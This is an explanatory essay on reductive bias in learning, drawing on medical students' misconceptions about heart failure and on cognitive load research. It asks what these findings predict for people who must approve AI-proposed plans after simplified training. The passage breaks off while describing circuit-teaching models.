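# Reductive bias: how simplified training hardens into expert misconceptions, and what this predicts for people who oversee AI plans

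## What reductive bias is, and why it concerns people who review AI plans

Reductive bias is the tendency to reduce important complexity when learning, teaching or representing a subject. Researchers in Illinois described it in the 1980s, after finding that medical students who had been taught correctly still held simple and wrong accounts of how the heart and blood vessels work. In *Cognitive Flexibility Theory*, Spiro, Coulson and colleagues (1988) attributed most of the errors they had identified to some form of oversimplification.

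The word "important" matters in that definition. A driver loses little when a road map leaves out hills, but a cyclist who plans a day's ride from the same map and assumes the ground is flat has missed something the ride depends on. Spiro, Feltovich and colleagues (1988), in *Multiple Analogies for Complex Concepts*, deny that they favour complication for its own sake, and say that teachers can and should present orderly material simply. Hoffman and Woods (2005), in *Toward a Theory of Complex and Cognitive Systems*, call the reductive tendency a necessary consequence of learning. That seems right, since anyone partway through a subject has to work with a simplified picture of it. The dispute is over what happens to that picture afterwards.

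*Cognitive Flexibility Theory* lists seven forms of the bias. In the most general one, people treat the irregular as regular, the changing as static, and interacting parts as independent. The others are narrower:

- relying on a single example, theory or analogy for a concept that needs several;
- reasoning from general principles with too little knowledge of how actual cases go;
- assuming that a concept works the same way in every context;
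- applying a fixed recipe to new cases;
- filing related pieces of knowledge in separate compartments;
- receiving knowledge passively, already packaged by a teacher or textbook.

The last item deliberately describes instruction as much as thought. Spiro, Vispoel and colleagues (1987), in *Knowledge Acquisition for Application*, wrote of a "conspiracy of convenience" in which simplified material is easier to teach, take notes on, test and write textbooks about. Feltovich, Spiro and Coulson (1991), in *Learning, Teaching and Testing for Complex Conceptual Understanding*, emphasized the learner's inclination to simplify, which educational practice sometimes supports. The label "reductive" therefore covers both habits of thought and teaching practices, and applying it to an error doesn't settle which of them produced it.

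People may also differ in how strongly they lean this way. In *Knowledge Acquisition for Application*, a final report to the US Army, Spiro, Feltovich and colleagues (1992) describe a questionnaire in which 60 medical students chose between simple and complex views of the world and of learning. Fifteen items on quite different subjects clustered together, so that a student who preferred the simple answer on one tended to prefer it on the rest. The questionnaire measured what students said they believed, not the errors they would make with a patient.

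### Misconceptions, mental models and analogies

A misconception is a stable, systematic wrong account of how something works. Kempton (1986), in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, interviewed people in depth about how they heat their homes and described two theories of the thermostat. In the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the room temperature and switches the furnace on or off. In the valve theory, it works like the knob on a gas cooker, so a higher setting makes the heat come faster. The valve theory is wrong, and Kempton estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans held it. It is a misconception, rather than a gap in knowledge (never having wondered how a thermostat works) or a slip (misreading the dial), because people who hold it rely on the same wrong account each time they set the temperature.

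Both theories are mental models, internal pictures of how a system works that people use to predict what it will do. The valve model predicts that a cold room will reach 20 degrees sooner with the dial at 30 than at 20. But an ordinary furnace runs at one rate, so the room takes just as long at either setting. Kempton adds that folk theories can be useful even where they contradict technical wisdom, which may help explain why people keep them. For example, a householder who turns the dial up does get a warmer room.

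Many mental models begin as analogies, which explain an unfamiliar thing (the target) by comparing it to a familiar one (the source). For example, a teacher might use water in pipes to explain electric current. Gray and Holyoak (2021) work through a comparison between a restaurant kitchen (the source) and a living cell (the target). Cooks correspond to ribosomes, the parts of a cell that assemble proteins, and dishes correspond to the proteins. A cook looks nothing like a ribosome, so the comparison rests on the role each plays in its own system. But kitchens do not reproduce by splitting in two, and they have nothing that matches the complex processes that regulate which genes a cell expresses. A student who knows only about kitchens cannot tell where the analogy stops being accurate.

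### Getting it right, in subjects without tidy rules

The Illinois group studied a stage of learning they called advanced knowledge acquisition, which comes after the introduction to a subject and before expertise. At this stage, the learner must get the concepts right and apply them. A person who has finished a beginners' course in Spanish and now has to negotiate a lease in it has reached this stage. Introductory courses often aim at exposure and test whether students can recognise or recall what they heard. Those tests may be poor predictors of how students will do at the next stage. In their 1992 report, Spiro and colleagues mention a study of students who had just finished a unit on the heart and circulation. Their scores on memory tests did not correlate positively with their scores on deep understanding or clinical application. The study covered one course at one stage, and unreliable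 tests could also hide a correlation, but the result is a reason to be cautious about treating good recall as a sign of understanding.

The other condition the group cared about was an ill-structured subject, one in which many concepts interact in each case and combine differently from case to case. Twentieth-century history is ill-structured, whereas going to an expensive restaurant is not, because one script covers nearly every visit. In the 1987 report, Spiro and colleagues point out that a textbook might file existentialist philosophy under "irrationality" when it belongs equally under "alienation", and that any single arrangement of chapters will hide connections a reader later needs. They also distinguish irregularity from complexity, using the example of the Old Executive Office Building beside the White House, whose façade is very complex but perfectly regular. Feltovich and colleagues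 give high blood pressure as a medical example. The relevant facts may concern resistance to blood flow in one patient, and the stretchiness of the vessels, the volume of blood or the balance of hormones in another, even though all these patients have the same diagnosis.

A domain can be well structured in theory but ill-structured in practice. Spiro and colleagues class mechanics as well structured and the engineering of an actual bridge as ill-structured, and they say the same of any unconstrained application of knowledge in the real world. That makes the ill-structured category very broad, perhaps too broad to distinguish one real task from another, and it includes almost any plan an AI system might propose for the world outside a test.

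### How this differs from biases in judgement

Readers who know the word "bias" from psychology will probably think of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who showed from the early 1970s that people estimate probabilities using rules of thumb that mislead them in predictable ways. For example, people who are told that a man is shy and tidy tend to guess that he is a librarian and not a farmer, even where farmers far outnumber librarians. They know what librarians and farmers are, but they weigh the evidence incorrectly.

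The valve theorist's mistake is of a different kind because it concerns what the device does. The 1992 report notes in an aside that biases in understanding a concept have some similarities to biases in judgement and decision making, but are not the same thing. The difference matters in practice because a lesson on base rates might improve the guess about the librarian but would not correct the valve theory.

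### Why the researchers chose medical students

Rand Spiro worked at the Center for the Study of Reading at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign. Paul Feltovich, in medical education, and Richard Coulson, in physiology, worked at Southern Illinois University School of Medicine. Their joint reports on medical students' errors date from 1986, and their funders included the US Army Research Institute, the Office of Naval Research and the Josiah Macy Foundation. *The nature of conceptual understanding in biomedicine* (Feltovich, Spiro and Coulson, 1988) set out their framework. They drew on the students' errors and their own misgivings about ordinary teaching to develop cognitive flexibility theory, a theory of instruction which holds that advanced learners need several representations of a concept and many varied cases.

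They called medical school an "archetype" of advanced knowledge acquisition. Its students have already encountered much of the biology but are not yet experts, and the public expects them to apply what they learn to real patients. Physiology, unlike history, also gives researchers a reasonably settled account to compare with the student's.

The group chose its topics by polling teachers at their own school and physicians nearby, then surveying medical schools across the United States and Canada. They asked for concepts that were both important to practice and persistently hard for students, and explored these few concepts at length through open-ended but focused questions. Choosing hard topics suited their purpose, but it means that the error rates they report, including those for heart failure, their best-known case, are weak evidence of how often students make mistakes on typical textbook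 material.

Feltovich and colleagues quote a student who made this kind of error about a patient with severe vomiting and diarrhoea. The student reasoned that vomiting loses acid and diarrhoea loses bicarbonate, a base, so "it's better to do both of them at the same time" because the two losses would keep the blood's acidity in the middle. Both premises are correct, but the conclusion treats acid and base as if they only had to balance each other, and it ignores how the body regulates fluid. A patient losing fluid both ways is almost certainly becoming more dehydrated. A teacher who checked the student's facts one at a time might have found nothing to correct until the conclusion.

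### The overseer's problem

An overseer is a person who must approve, reject or question what an AI system proposes. Overseers have a problem when the system proposes a plan they cannot yet follow. Somebody teaches them a simplified model of the plan, and they must use that model to judge the plan itself.

Suppose an AI system proposes a new way of stocking medicines across forty hospitals. The managers who must approve the plan cannot see how the system arrived at its thousands of order quantities. In a morning's training, an engineer tells them that each hospital holds a reserve of every drug and that the system sets the size of the reserve from past use. This is true, but it leaves out that the plan also relies on hospitals borrowing from one another, and so keeps each reserve small. If a shortage struck ten hospitals at once, they would all be trying to borrow the same stock. Managers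 who picture forty separate reserves have no reason to ask about this, and they may well approve the plan feeling that they understand it.

The managers here have treated interacting parts as independent, an example of the most general form of reductive bias on the 1988 list. Whether real overseers would do the same needs to be tested, and medical training is the nearest case that researchers have studied closely. Like the managers, medical students are capable adults who are no longer beginners. They learn from simplified models, then face cases where the omitted detail can decide the outcome. The researchers could also compare what the students believed with what their textbooks and teachers had told them, which let them look for the source of an error as well as the error itself.

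Overseers differ from medical students in ways that could strengthen or weaken the prediction. Medical students study for years, whereas an overseer may get a morning of training, which leaves less time for a wrong model to take hold and less time for anyone to correct it. A physiology teacher knows the full account and chooses what to leave out, but the person who explains an AI plan may know only part of it, or may be passing on a summary that the system wrote. *Keeping it too simple* (Feltovich, Hoffman and colleagues, 2004) extends the reductive tendency to engineers who design complex systems for others, arguing that they face the same challenges in their work as users face in theirs. If so, the simplified model may lack something important before any overseer learns it.

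Our expectations of overseers should depend on which of four serious accounts of misconceptions is correct. Spiro, Feltovich and Coulson hold that early simplifications harden because learners use the simple model to filter the fuller material that comes later. Defenders of starting simple reply that a well-chosen first model does no lasting harm if later lessons can add to it without retracting any of it. A third view is that most learners have no stable wrong model, and that their errors come from loose fragments of intuition they put together on the spot. The fourth is that people do learn the correct account, but the old intuition survives beside it and they have to suppress it each time.

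These views differ on whether the simplification causes the error or learners would have made it anyway, whether later teaching can undo it, and whether people who supervise machines show the same pattern as people who study hearts and circuits.

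## The view that early simplifications harden: medical students on heart failure

Spiro, Feltovich and Coulson claim that students oversimplify, and also that methods which help beginners can hold them back later, so that they have to undo some of their early learning to progress further towards expertise. In their 1992 report, Spiro and colleagues say that researchers had largely missed this because most studies of learning strategies did not examine how early learning affects later learning.

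They describe two ways this happens. First, a student who already has a simple, satisfying model reads the fuller material through it, overlooking what doesn't fit or reinterpreting it until it does. Second, the student keeps the habits that worked in the introductory course, such as learning one topic at a time from its clearest examples, and teachers of advanced courses often do the same. The group expect trouble with concepts that have many things going on at once, involve abstract quantities such as rates, contradict common sense, or work differently from case to case.

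### The forms the bias took among medical students

The seven forms on the 1988 list were general. In 1991, Feltovich and colleagues gave a longer list and illustrated each form with an error they had met in medical students. These are the main ones:

- **Treating a changing thing as a fixed one.** Cardiac output is a rate, the volume of blood the heart moves each minute. Students often treat a rise in output as a rise in the amount of blood, so they expect the pressure in the veins to go up when it actually goes down.
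- **Giving one cause where there are several.** Students assume that a single mechanism explains a curve along its whole length, though different mechanisms govern different stretches of it.
- **Dropping dimensions.** The force of a muscle depends on its physical structure and on how strongly the cell's chemistry activates it. Students attend to the structure and neglect the activation.
- **Treating similar things as the same.** Students confuse the density of blood (how heavy a given volume is) with its viscosity (how thick or sticky it is).
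- **Cutting a continuous process into steps.** Students picture the circulation as a series of separate events, then misunderstand how the flow out of the heart relates to the flow into it.
- **Treating parts as independent.** Students take what a single fibre does in a laboratory and assume it does the same inside a beating heart.
- **Stopping at a description.** Failing hearts are usually large, so students take the enlargement for the cause.

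The list is useful for sorting known errors, but it is loose enough to fit almost any error. For example, the 1992 report classifies the belief that only small blood vessels resist blood flow as reductive. Students who believe this treat a general principle as a special case, so they see the subject as less uniform than it is. If the list covers errors that understate uniformity as well as errors that overstate it, then fitting the list is weak evidence that simplification produced an error. The group's better evidence comes from following one error in detail.

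### How a muscle produces force

That error concerns what happens inside the muscle cell. A muscle fibre contains long chains of tiny units called sarcomeres. In each sarcomere, thin filaments of the protein actin attach to both ends and reach inwards. Thicker filaments of another protein, myosin, lie in the middle, with small arms sticking out. During a contraction, the arms grip the actin, pull it one stroke towards the middle, let go, and grip again further out. This brings the ends of the sarcomere closer together, but the filaments stay the same length. Physiologists call this the sliding filament theory.

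The arms work something like a team hauling in a rope. The team pulls weakly if only a few members can reach the rope, or if everyone can reach it but only a few are hauling. In a muscle, how many arms can reach depends on how far the actin and myosin overlap. How many of those pull depends on activation, the chemical process that makes gripping sites on the actin available and powers the strokes.

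Physiologists measure the effect of length by removing a fibre from an animal, holding it at different lengths and stimulating it to contract as hard as it can at each one. In skeletal muscle, the kind that moves the limbs, the tension rises as the fibre gets longer, levels off, and then falls. It falls because there is less overlap, so fewer arms can reach the actin. Physiologists call the graph the length-tension curve, and the falling part its descending limb.

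### The wrong account and the group's correction

In congestive heart failure, the heart no longer pumps enough blood for the body's needs. Many of the students said this happens because the heart gets too big, which stretches its fibres until the actin and myosin barely overlap and the muscle can no longer pull hard enough. A second-year student pictured the myosin arms as "sort of like little guys towing" and said the failing heart had gone over an edge, beyond which more stretching only weakened it. An established cardiovascular physician gave much the same explanation, and the researchers also found it in a 1982 textbook of clinical cardiology.

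Spiro and colleagues respond that the arms can reach the actin, but too few of them pull. They describe the failing heart as "sick" muscle that does not get enough energy to do its job, probably because of some mixture of damaged sarcomeres, faulty activation chemistry and altered ion pumps (the proteins that move charged particles such as calcium across membranes). They expected laboratories to find further defects. The heart does enlarge, but as a result of the failure. Its fibres do not reach the lengths at which overlap runs out, partly because a mesh of collagen limits how far they stretch. When fibres start to become too long, the heart adds new sarcomeres to the chain, and each sarcomere returns to a more normal length.

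Current physiology supports the main correction. Heart muscle strongly resists being stretched past the lengths at which its filaments overlap well. When extra blood stretches a healthy heart, its filaments become more sensitive to calcium, which is a change in activation. Cardiologists now describe failing muscle in terms of poor calcium handling, energy shortage, altered gene activity, lost filaments, dying cells and scarring.

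But "failing activation" is also a simplification. In roughly half of all patients with heart failure, the heart still ejects a normal share of the blood it holds, and the problem is often that its walls are too stiff for it to fill well. Enlargement can also do harm, because the wall of a wider chamber has to bear more tension to produce the same pressure. So a student who said that enlargement makes heart failure worse would be right, as long as they didn't attribute this to the filaments sliding apart.

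### Four beliefs behind the error

The group broke the overstretching account into four beliefs and looked for ways the student, the teacher and the laboratory might have contributed to each one.

The first belief is that overlap explains the entire length-tension curve, including the low tension at short lengths. The group say that tension is low there because activation shuts down automatically when a fibre becomes short. When experimenters override the shutdown, tension rises to about the plateau level. Students prefer one explanation for one smooth curve, and the medical maxim "never two if one will do" encourages them. Many also picture the filaments as a rowing crew, whose oars would tangle in a shorter boat. Teachers find the mechanics easier to explain than the chemistry, which is complicated and in places disputed. Textbooks print the curve at a single level of activation because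 showing how it changes with activation would need a third axis. This follows laboratory practice, in which experimenters held activation at its maximum. They had chosen frog leg muscle mainly for convenience, because it was large and easy to remove and mount, and British law on animal experiments did not count amphibians as animals.

The students may have been less wrong about this than the group thought. Standard physiology textbooks still explain part of the drop in force at short lengths mechanically, because actin filaments from opposite ends of the sarcomere overlap and the myosin presses against its ends. The overstretching account depends on what happens at long lengths, so this doesn't change the main error.

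The second belief is that heart muscle has the same length-tension curve as skeletal muscle. Heart muscle's tension keeps rising at lengths where skeletal muscle's falls, and its curve has no descending limb because the fibres tear first. Heart muscle also twitches at less than full activation, so it can produce a wide range of forces at any one length. Students rarely stated this belief outright. The group inferred it from the way students used the skeletal curve when asked about the heart. The two muscles share sarcomeres, actin and myosin, and students assumed they were alike in other ways too. Textbooks introduced heart muscle with the skeletal curve and rarely printed the cardiac one. Laboratory researchers had also made the two muscles look more alike than they are. They used papillary muscle because it is straight and easy to mount, although it controls the heart's valves and does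 not pump blood. They also used drugs to force it into a sustained contraction that heart muscle never produces naturally.

The third belief extends the length-tension curve from a single fibre to the whole heart. A ventricle (one of the heart's two main pumping chambers) contracts harder when more blood fills it, which physiologists call the Frank-Starling relationship. Students took the graph of this relationship to be the length-tension curve. The two graphs look similar, and volume resembles length much as pumping force resembles tension, but the match is poor because fibre length grows much more slowly than volume. If a ventricle were a sphere, doubling its volume would lengthen the fibres around it by only about 26%. Most of the Frank-Starling effect therefore takes place within a narrow range of fibre lengths, and the group attribute it to activation. They think students wrongly assumed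 that a whole behaves like the sum of its parts. Textbooks again drew the graph at one level of activation, and some showed a small downturn at very large volumes. That downturn appears when experimenters fill a heart so full that they destroy the muscle. It does not occur in a living person, but without that explanation the graph appears to show a heart weakening because it is too full.

The fourth belief is the conclusion that heart failure results from stretch. Students knew that failing hearts are large and thought their size caused the failure. Clinical teachers reinforced this by emphasizing the enlarged heart, which doctors monitor to judge how severe the failure is. Textbooks covered heart failure and the growth of new sarcomeres in separate sections, so a reader could easily miss that the growth protects against overstretching. The group do not trace this last belief to any laboratory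 practice.

### Why correcting one belief may not be enough

Spiro and colleagues propose that the four beliefs form a network in which each one makes the others easier to hold. They accept that students probably reason partly in a faulty chain: fibres weaken when stretched, heart fibres are fibres, the heart is made of them, so a stretched heart weakens. But they think such a chain is too weak to explain how the error survived a correct textbook.

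The second and third beliefs support each other. If heart muscle has a descending limb, the Frank-Starling graph ought to turn down at large volumes, and if the graph turns down, heart muscle presumably has a descending limb. Neither claim holds for a living heart, but a student who encounters one will find the other unsurprising. Size also appears throughout the account, as the length of a fibre, the volume of a ventricle and the bulk of a failing heart, so it comes to seem important everywhere. A student can reach the error by starting from the fibre and working out what stretching would do to a heart, or by starting from an enlarged heart and looking for something that would make it weak.

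Suppose a lecturer tells the class, correctly, that heart muscle has no descending limb. A student who accepts this still remembers the downturn on the Frank-Starling graph and the X-rays of enlarged hearts, and may well treat the point as a technicality about isolated fibres.

The students' knowledge of activation supports the idea that the problem lay in the connections. When the group asked about activation directly, students often described parts of it correctly, but they then left it out when they explained heart failure. A teacher who tested activation and heart failure in separate questions could have concluded that these students needed no help with activation.

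In their 1991 paper, Feltovich and colleagues list conditions that should make a misconception stable: it is easier to think with than the truth, fits the learner's basic sense of how things work, brings familiar examples to mind, has parts that support one another, and is backed by teachers or textbooks. The overstretching account meets all of these conditions. A teacher could also check a simplified explanation against them before using it.

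The network is still a hypothesis, as the group acknowledge. They inferred the links from what students said and from how the ideas fit together. In the 1992 report they give a count only for the overall error, not for how often the four beliefs occurred in the same student. If the beliefs form a chain, a student who gives up one of them should also give up the conclusion, but if they form a network, the student should keep the conclusion for a while. The group could have tested this by correcting one belief and interviewing the same students again, but they did not.

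### The interviews and the count

The researchers interviewed each student individually for about two hours per concept. They always began by asking what analogies or other models the student used to think about the concept. They then asked a broad, open question, placed early so that later prompts could not influence the answer. The questions then narrowed to definitions and basic elements before widening again to combinations of ideas and clinical problems, a sequence the researchers compare to an hourglass. Students talked for as long as they liked while a researcher observed and then asked about what they had said. The researchers recorded the sessions and looked for patterns within a student's answers and across related concepts.

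Seven of 14 first-year students and 11 of 14 second-year students gave overstretching as an explanation of heart failure, which is 18 of 28 (64%) overall. All 28 had recently finished the cardiovascular part of that year's curriculum. The researchers regard these figures as conservative because they counted only clear statements of the error. But they included students who mentioned overstretching alongside other mechanisms, so some of the 18 also had the correct account.

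The students' main assigned cardiovascular textbook, published in 1977, explained heart failure by activation, and its chapter on the subject did not mention overstretching. The students had still come away with the overstretching explanation. In its other research, the group could often trace an error directly to the assigned reading, but it could not do so here.

The earlier finding that memory scores did not rise with understanding scores helps explain how such an error could go unnoticed. A student can earn full marks for recalling the sliding filament theory, the length-tension curve and the Frank-Starling relationship, and still combine them into the overstretching account. Spiro and colleagues suggest that tightly separated knowledge is easier to remember accurately but harder to use. If that is right, some of the students who did best on recall tests could be poorly prepared to apply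 what they knew.

### How far the evidence supports the claim

The study tested only 28 students from one programme, so the true rate among similar students could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 79%. The error was nevertheless common among these students, who had just covered the topic, and even a rate of 46% would be a serious problem for a medical school.

The evidence for a rise from first to second year is much weaker. The two years were different groups of students, and if their true rates were the same, chance would produce a gap at least this wide nearly a quarter of the time. The scoring might also have widened the gap, because only clear statements counted, and second-year students, who had spent longer studying the heart, were probably better able to state any account clearly. The comparison gives no sign that another year of teaching removed the error, but it cannot show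 that the extra year made things worse.

Some students may have learned the error from people who believed it. The researchers taught at the medical school and say that they had often seen colleagues pass this explanation on, and at least one textbook on clinical cardiology stated it outright. Even the assigned textbook printed a Frank-Starling graph with the small downturn, although a caveat followed on the next page. A student could therefore have picked up the misconception directly from a lecture, without any early simplification hardening into it.

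Much of the error consists of material that students could only have met in lessons, such as actin, which supports the group's view. Students also left activation out of their explanations of heart failure, just as textbooks had left it out of the curves. This is the best evidence that teaching shaped the error.

The students could still have drawn this conclusion from everyday experience. They often compared the failing heart to a saggy, overstretched balloon, and most people have seen worn-out elastic go slack. *First-year medical students' conceptual understanding of and resistance to conceptual change* (Mikkila-Erdmann, Sodervik and colleagues, 2012) points out that medical students often already have ideas about the heart and circulation when they start their course. The students may have expected a big heart to be a weak one before their lessons gave them a plausible mechanism for it.

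The study couldn't separate these explanations because it had no comparison group; every student had learned about muscle in the usual simplified way. To test them, a school could randomly assign half its students to begin with heart muscle, using graphs that show activation, and the other half to begin with the skeletal curve, then interview them all a year later. If the overstretching account were much rarer among students who began with heart muscle, the simplification would be a cause, but if it were equally common in both groups, intuition or later teaching would be the more likely explanation.

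The group varied in how strongly it stated the causal claim. In 1988, Spiro and colleagues raised the possibility that introductory learning lays foundations that interfere with later learning, and declared that "that possibility is an actuality". Three years later, Feltovich and colleagues wrote that the misconceptions seemed "at least partially traceable" to strategies of the kind found in introductory learning. The heart-failure interviews support this weaker claim but don't yet justify the stronger one.

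### Later studies of medical students and doctors

Later researchers have studied related errors in larger groups and in people with more training. Kaufman (1992), in *Conceptual Understanding of Complex Biomedical Concepts*, questioned a premedical student, medical students, resident physicians and cardiologists about blood flow out of the heart and back. Their models of the circulation improved with expertise, but Kaufman found significant misconceptions and biases at every level, so expertise evidently does not always remove early errors.

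The most informative recent figures come from a Hamburg study, *Intuitive concepts in internal medicine and their occurrence in undergraduate medical students* (2022). Harendza and Herzog interviewed eight specialists and collected 17 intuitive but wrong ideas on subjects such as heart attacks, antibiotics and pacemakers. They turned each into a short patient case with four possible answers: the correct one, the intuitive one, "both are incorrect" and "I am not sure". In June 2015, 317 students in their second semester, sixth semester or final year took the test online.

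| | Second semester | Sixth semester | Final year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 22.6% | 32.1% | 39.1% |
| "I am not sure" | 32.0% | 16.8% | 5.7% |
| Intuitive wrong answer | about 40% | about 40% | about 40% |

Between the second semester and the final year, "not sure" answers fell by about 26 percentage points, while correct answers rose by only about 16 and wrong answers by the remaining 10. If these groups stand for stages of the same training, students' willingness to commit to an answer grew faster than their accuracy. This is worse than a constant error rate for anyone who relies on a doctor's confidence as a guide.

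The overall figure combines different patterns for different ideas. Final-year students were significantly less likely than second-semester students to choose the intuitive answer on four of the questions, and significantly more likely on two. So we can't conclude that training leaves all such ideas unchanged.

The test has weaknesses too. Students had nine minutes for 17 cases, about half a minute each, which favours quick intuitive answers. Only 27% of those invited took part, and Harendza and Herzog compared different students at each stage. They concede that some students may have guessed, since "both are incorrect" was not a very tempting alternative.

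Harendza and Herzog trace such ideas mainly to everyday notions that people bring to medicine, and they did not examine whether a simplified lesson had produced any of them. Their figures fit equally well with the claim that errors harden after an early simplification and with the claim that people keep an old intuition and fall back on it under time pressure.

Confidence matters because a person who doubts an answer can ask someone else. *Informing the uninformed* (Versteeg, Wijnen-Meijer and Steendijk, 2018) tested students for misconceptions about the heart and circulation in several stages, and also measured how sure they were of their answers. Harendza and Herzog report that when students chose an intuitive wrong answer, they were highly confident nearly a third of the time. That is worrying, but in the other two-thirds or so of cases the students had some doubt, which an alert teacher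 could use.

Some evidence suggests that these errors affect work with patients. In *Conceptual change challenges in medicine during professional development*, Södervik, Mikkilä-Erdmann and Chi studied medical students' understanding of the cardiovascular system over the first three years of their course and also gave them a patient case. Students with misconceptions were more likely to give lower-level answers when they had to apply their knowledge clinically. This link doesn't prove that the misconceptions caused the poorer answers, since weaker students might be worse at both tasks for unrelated reasons. But it is evidence against the idea that the errors are harmless because students set them aside when they meet a patient.

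The literature is still small. Badenhorst, Mamede and colleagues (2021) tested 987 medical students across a whole curriculum, with eight questions on subjects including the heart, breathing and cell division. They noted that there was still little research on which basic concepts students commonly misunderstand and why. The later work makes it more credible that errors persist among medical students and some doctors, but it adds little evidence on whether simplified first lessons cause them.

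### Four warnings about teaching step by step

The group drew practical conclusions from the heart-failure study while that question was still open. Spiro and colleagues accept that teachers can sometimes start with a simple version and build on it successfully, but they give four warnings about when this is likely to fail.

One reason early simplifications harden is that a simple first version can make learners feel that they understand, so they stop looking for more. The overstretching account can have this effect because it explains the large heart, uses a theory the student has worked hard to learn, and leaves no obvious question open.

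Later attempts to correct the simple version may also fail, because students play down the differences between the new material and the model they already hold, or patch one part of the model and keep the rest. This is the warning that the figures from the heart-failure study support most directly, because many students gave the wrong account even though they had access to the right one. But the researchers did not observe students reading the correct explanation and explaining it away, so this process is inferred from the result.

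A different problem arises when the parts of a subject cannot be understood separately. A whole heart limits stretching and grows new sarcomeres. Even an accurate description of a single fibre leaves this out, so a student cannot understand the heart just by combining facts about fibres. Some AI plans may have the same problem. In the earlier example of the forty hospitals, an engineer who explains the reserves today but leaves the borrowing until next week gives the managers a wrong idea of why the reserves are safe.

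Finally, learners who start with simplifications may get into the habit of simplifying and carry it into material that needs a different approach. The heart-failure study supports this warning least, because it didn't follow students from one subject to another. Some students consistently preferred simple views of the world on the questionnaire, which is compatible with such a habit but cannot show that introductory teaching created it.

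Two of these warnings, the false sense of understanding and the failed correction, apply most strongly when the first model contains a claim that later lessons must correct. The students who learned the skeletal muscle curve as a model for the heart had to unlearn its descending limb, which heart muscle does not have. A teacher might instead have started with a simple account of heart muscle that left out a lot but didn't need to be corrected later.

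## The view that teaching should start simple and add detail

People who favour starting simple argue that a beginner cannot take in a complex system all at once, so a teacher has to choose what comes first, and that a well-chosen first lesson leaves nothing to unlearn. The evidence for the first claim comes mostly from research on memory, and the evidence for the second comes mostly from attempts to teach electric circuits through a planned series of models.

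### Why beginners learn little from the whole system

John Sweller, a psychologist at the University of New South Wales, and his colleagues developed cognitive load theory from the late 1980s. The theory bases teaching advice on the limits of working memory, which holds whatever a person is thinking about at the moment. According to *Cognitive Load Theory and Complex Learning* (van Merriënboer and Sweller, 2005), people lose almost all new information from working memory after about 20 seconds unless they rehearse it. Working memory also has a small capacity, and theorists in this tradition think a person may be able to work on only two or three new, interacting items at once.

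These limits apply only to new information. A trained pianist sees a familiar chord as one thing, whereas a beginner sees four separate notes. Long-term memory stores such patterns, which psychologists call schemas, and van Merriënboer and Sweller know of no limit on how much material from long-term memory a person can handle. Experts therefore have fewer separate things to keep in mind, which lets them think about a complicated system.

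A subject is also harder to learn when its elements interact. De Jong (2009), in *Cognitive load theory, educational research, and instructional design*, contrasts learning vocabulary with learning grammar. A student of Spanish can learn the word for "dog" without knowing the word for "bread", but has to consider all the words of a sentence together to put them in the right order. An electric circuit is like grammar because what one component does depends on the others. A beginner who studies the whole circuit at once forgets some of the parts before working out how they relate, and may learn very little.

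In a critical review of the theory, De Jong points out that difficulty depends on more than the number of interacting elements. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which involves moving disks between pegs, children find it considerably harder to finish with a disk on every peg than with all the disks on one, even when both versions take the same number of moves. People also struggle when they have put a concept in the wrong category, for example by thinking of force as a substance. The medical students who treated cardiac output as an amount of blood, when it is a rate, may have had this kind of trouble, and a lesson with fewer elements wouldn't necessarily have helped them.

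### Parts first, then the whole

Pollock, Chandler and Sweller (2002), in *Assimilating complex information*, tested a way around the memory limit in four experiments. In the first phase, one group studied the elements of a complex topic one at a time, without the connections between them, while the control group studied the complete material. Both groups studied the complete material in the second phase. Beginners learned more if they started with the separate elements.

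The benefit depended on how much the learners already knew. Blayney, Kalyuga and Sweller (2010), in *Interactions between the isolated–interactive elements effect and levels of learner expertise*, found that first-year accounting students with less knowledge gained from studying the elements separately, while those with more did better with the full version. The researchers later noted that the difference among the more knowledgeable students was not statistically significant.

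They therefore ran the test again with 171 accounting students (Blayney, Kalyuga and Sweller, 2015, *Using Cognitive Load Theory to Tailor Instruction to Levels of Accounting Students' Expertise*). One problem asked how much raw material a firm should buy for February. The student had to find the planned change in the stock of finished products (3 units), add expected sales (120) to get production (123), and multiply by the 50 kilograms of material in each unit (6,150). Finally, the student had to adjust for the change in the stock of raw material. One group filled in a spreadsheet cell for each intermediate step before giving the answer. The other group typed the whole calculation into one cell as a single formula. Both groups could consult worked examples and practised for 30 minutes before a ten-question test.

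The researchers used five questions at the start of the session to divide the students, counting anyone who got at least three right as more knowledgeable. These were the average scores out of ten on the final test:

| | Separate steps | One formula |
|---|---|---|
| Less knowledgeable (110 students) | 5.98 | 5.15 |
| More knowledgeable (61 students) | 7.08 | 8.36 |

The more knowledgeable students scored 1.28 marks lower with the separate steps, and this time the difference was significant. The less knowledgeable students scored 0.83 marks higher with the steps, but this could easily be chance. The data are compatible with anything from a slight loss to a true gain of almost two marks.

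Sweller's group call this the expertise reversal effect. A method that helps beginners can hinder people who know more, because they have to reconcile the extra guidance with what they already know. Clarke, Ayres and Sweller (2005) found something similar when they taught mathematics through spreadsheets. Students who were new to spreadsheets learned more if they studied the software first, but that order made learning less efficient for experienced users.

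Blayney and colleagues suggest that the beginners in 2015 gained little because they already knew too much. This is plausible, since those beginners averaged about 1.6 out of 5 on the opening questions, as did the entire 2010 sample, including its stronger students. But the researchers offered this explanation after seeing the result. De Jong criticises the field for such explanations, whereas Sweller, in a 2023 retrospective, argues that each failure to replicate has helped develop the theory. Both may be right, but a teacher needs to know beforehand which students count as beginners.

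A second experiment partly met this need by using the same dividing line from the start. The researchers gave 46 students the format that suited their opening score and assigned 39 others to a format at random. The matched group averaged 7.17 and the random group 5.97. This supports matching the lesson to the learner, but it doesn't show whether the gain came from the beginners, the stronger students or both.

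The accounting experiments are good evidence about how to get beginners started, but they are a limited reply to the medical research because they were not designed to detect hardened misconceptions. Students took the final test in the same 50-minute session as the lesson, so it could not show whether a simple model causes trouble months later. The researchers also marked each answer only as right or wrong, so a student with a firmly held false theory would score the same as one who had no idea.

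### Circuit models that build on one another

The psychologists Barbara White and John Frederiksen paid more attention to what students believed. Their 1986 paper, *Intelligent Tutoring Systems Based Upon Qualitative Model Evolutions*, describes a computer tutor that takes students through increasingly sophisticated models of a circuit. Suppose the circuit contains a battery, a switch, a bulb and an adjustable resistor.

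The first models, called zero-order, deal only with whether the bulb is on or off. The bulb lights if conducting paths connect it to both sides of the battery and no path without resistance bypasses it. First-order models add the direction of change, so the student can work out that the bulb gets dimmer as the resistance rises. The student learns to calculate the bulb's brightness only after learning these models. All the models explain the circuit in terms of voltage, so the student doesn't have to replace the explanations learned at the start.

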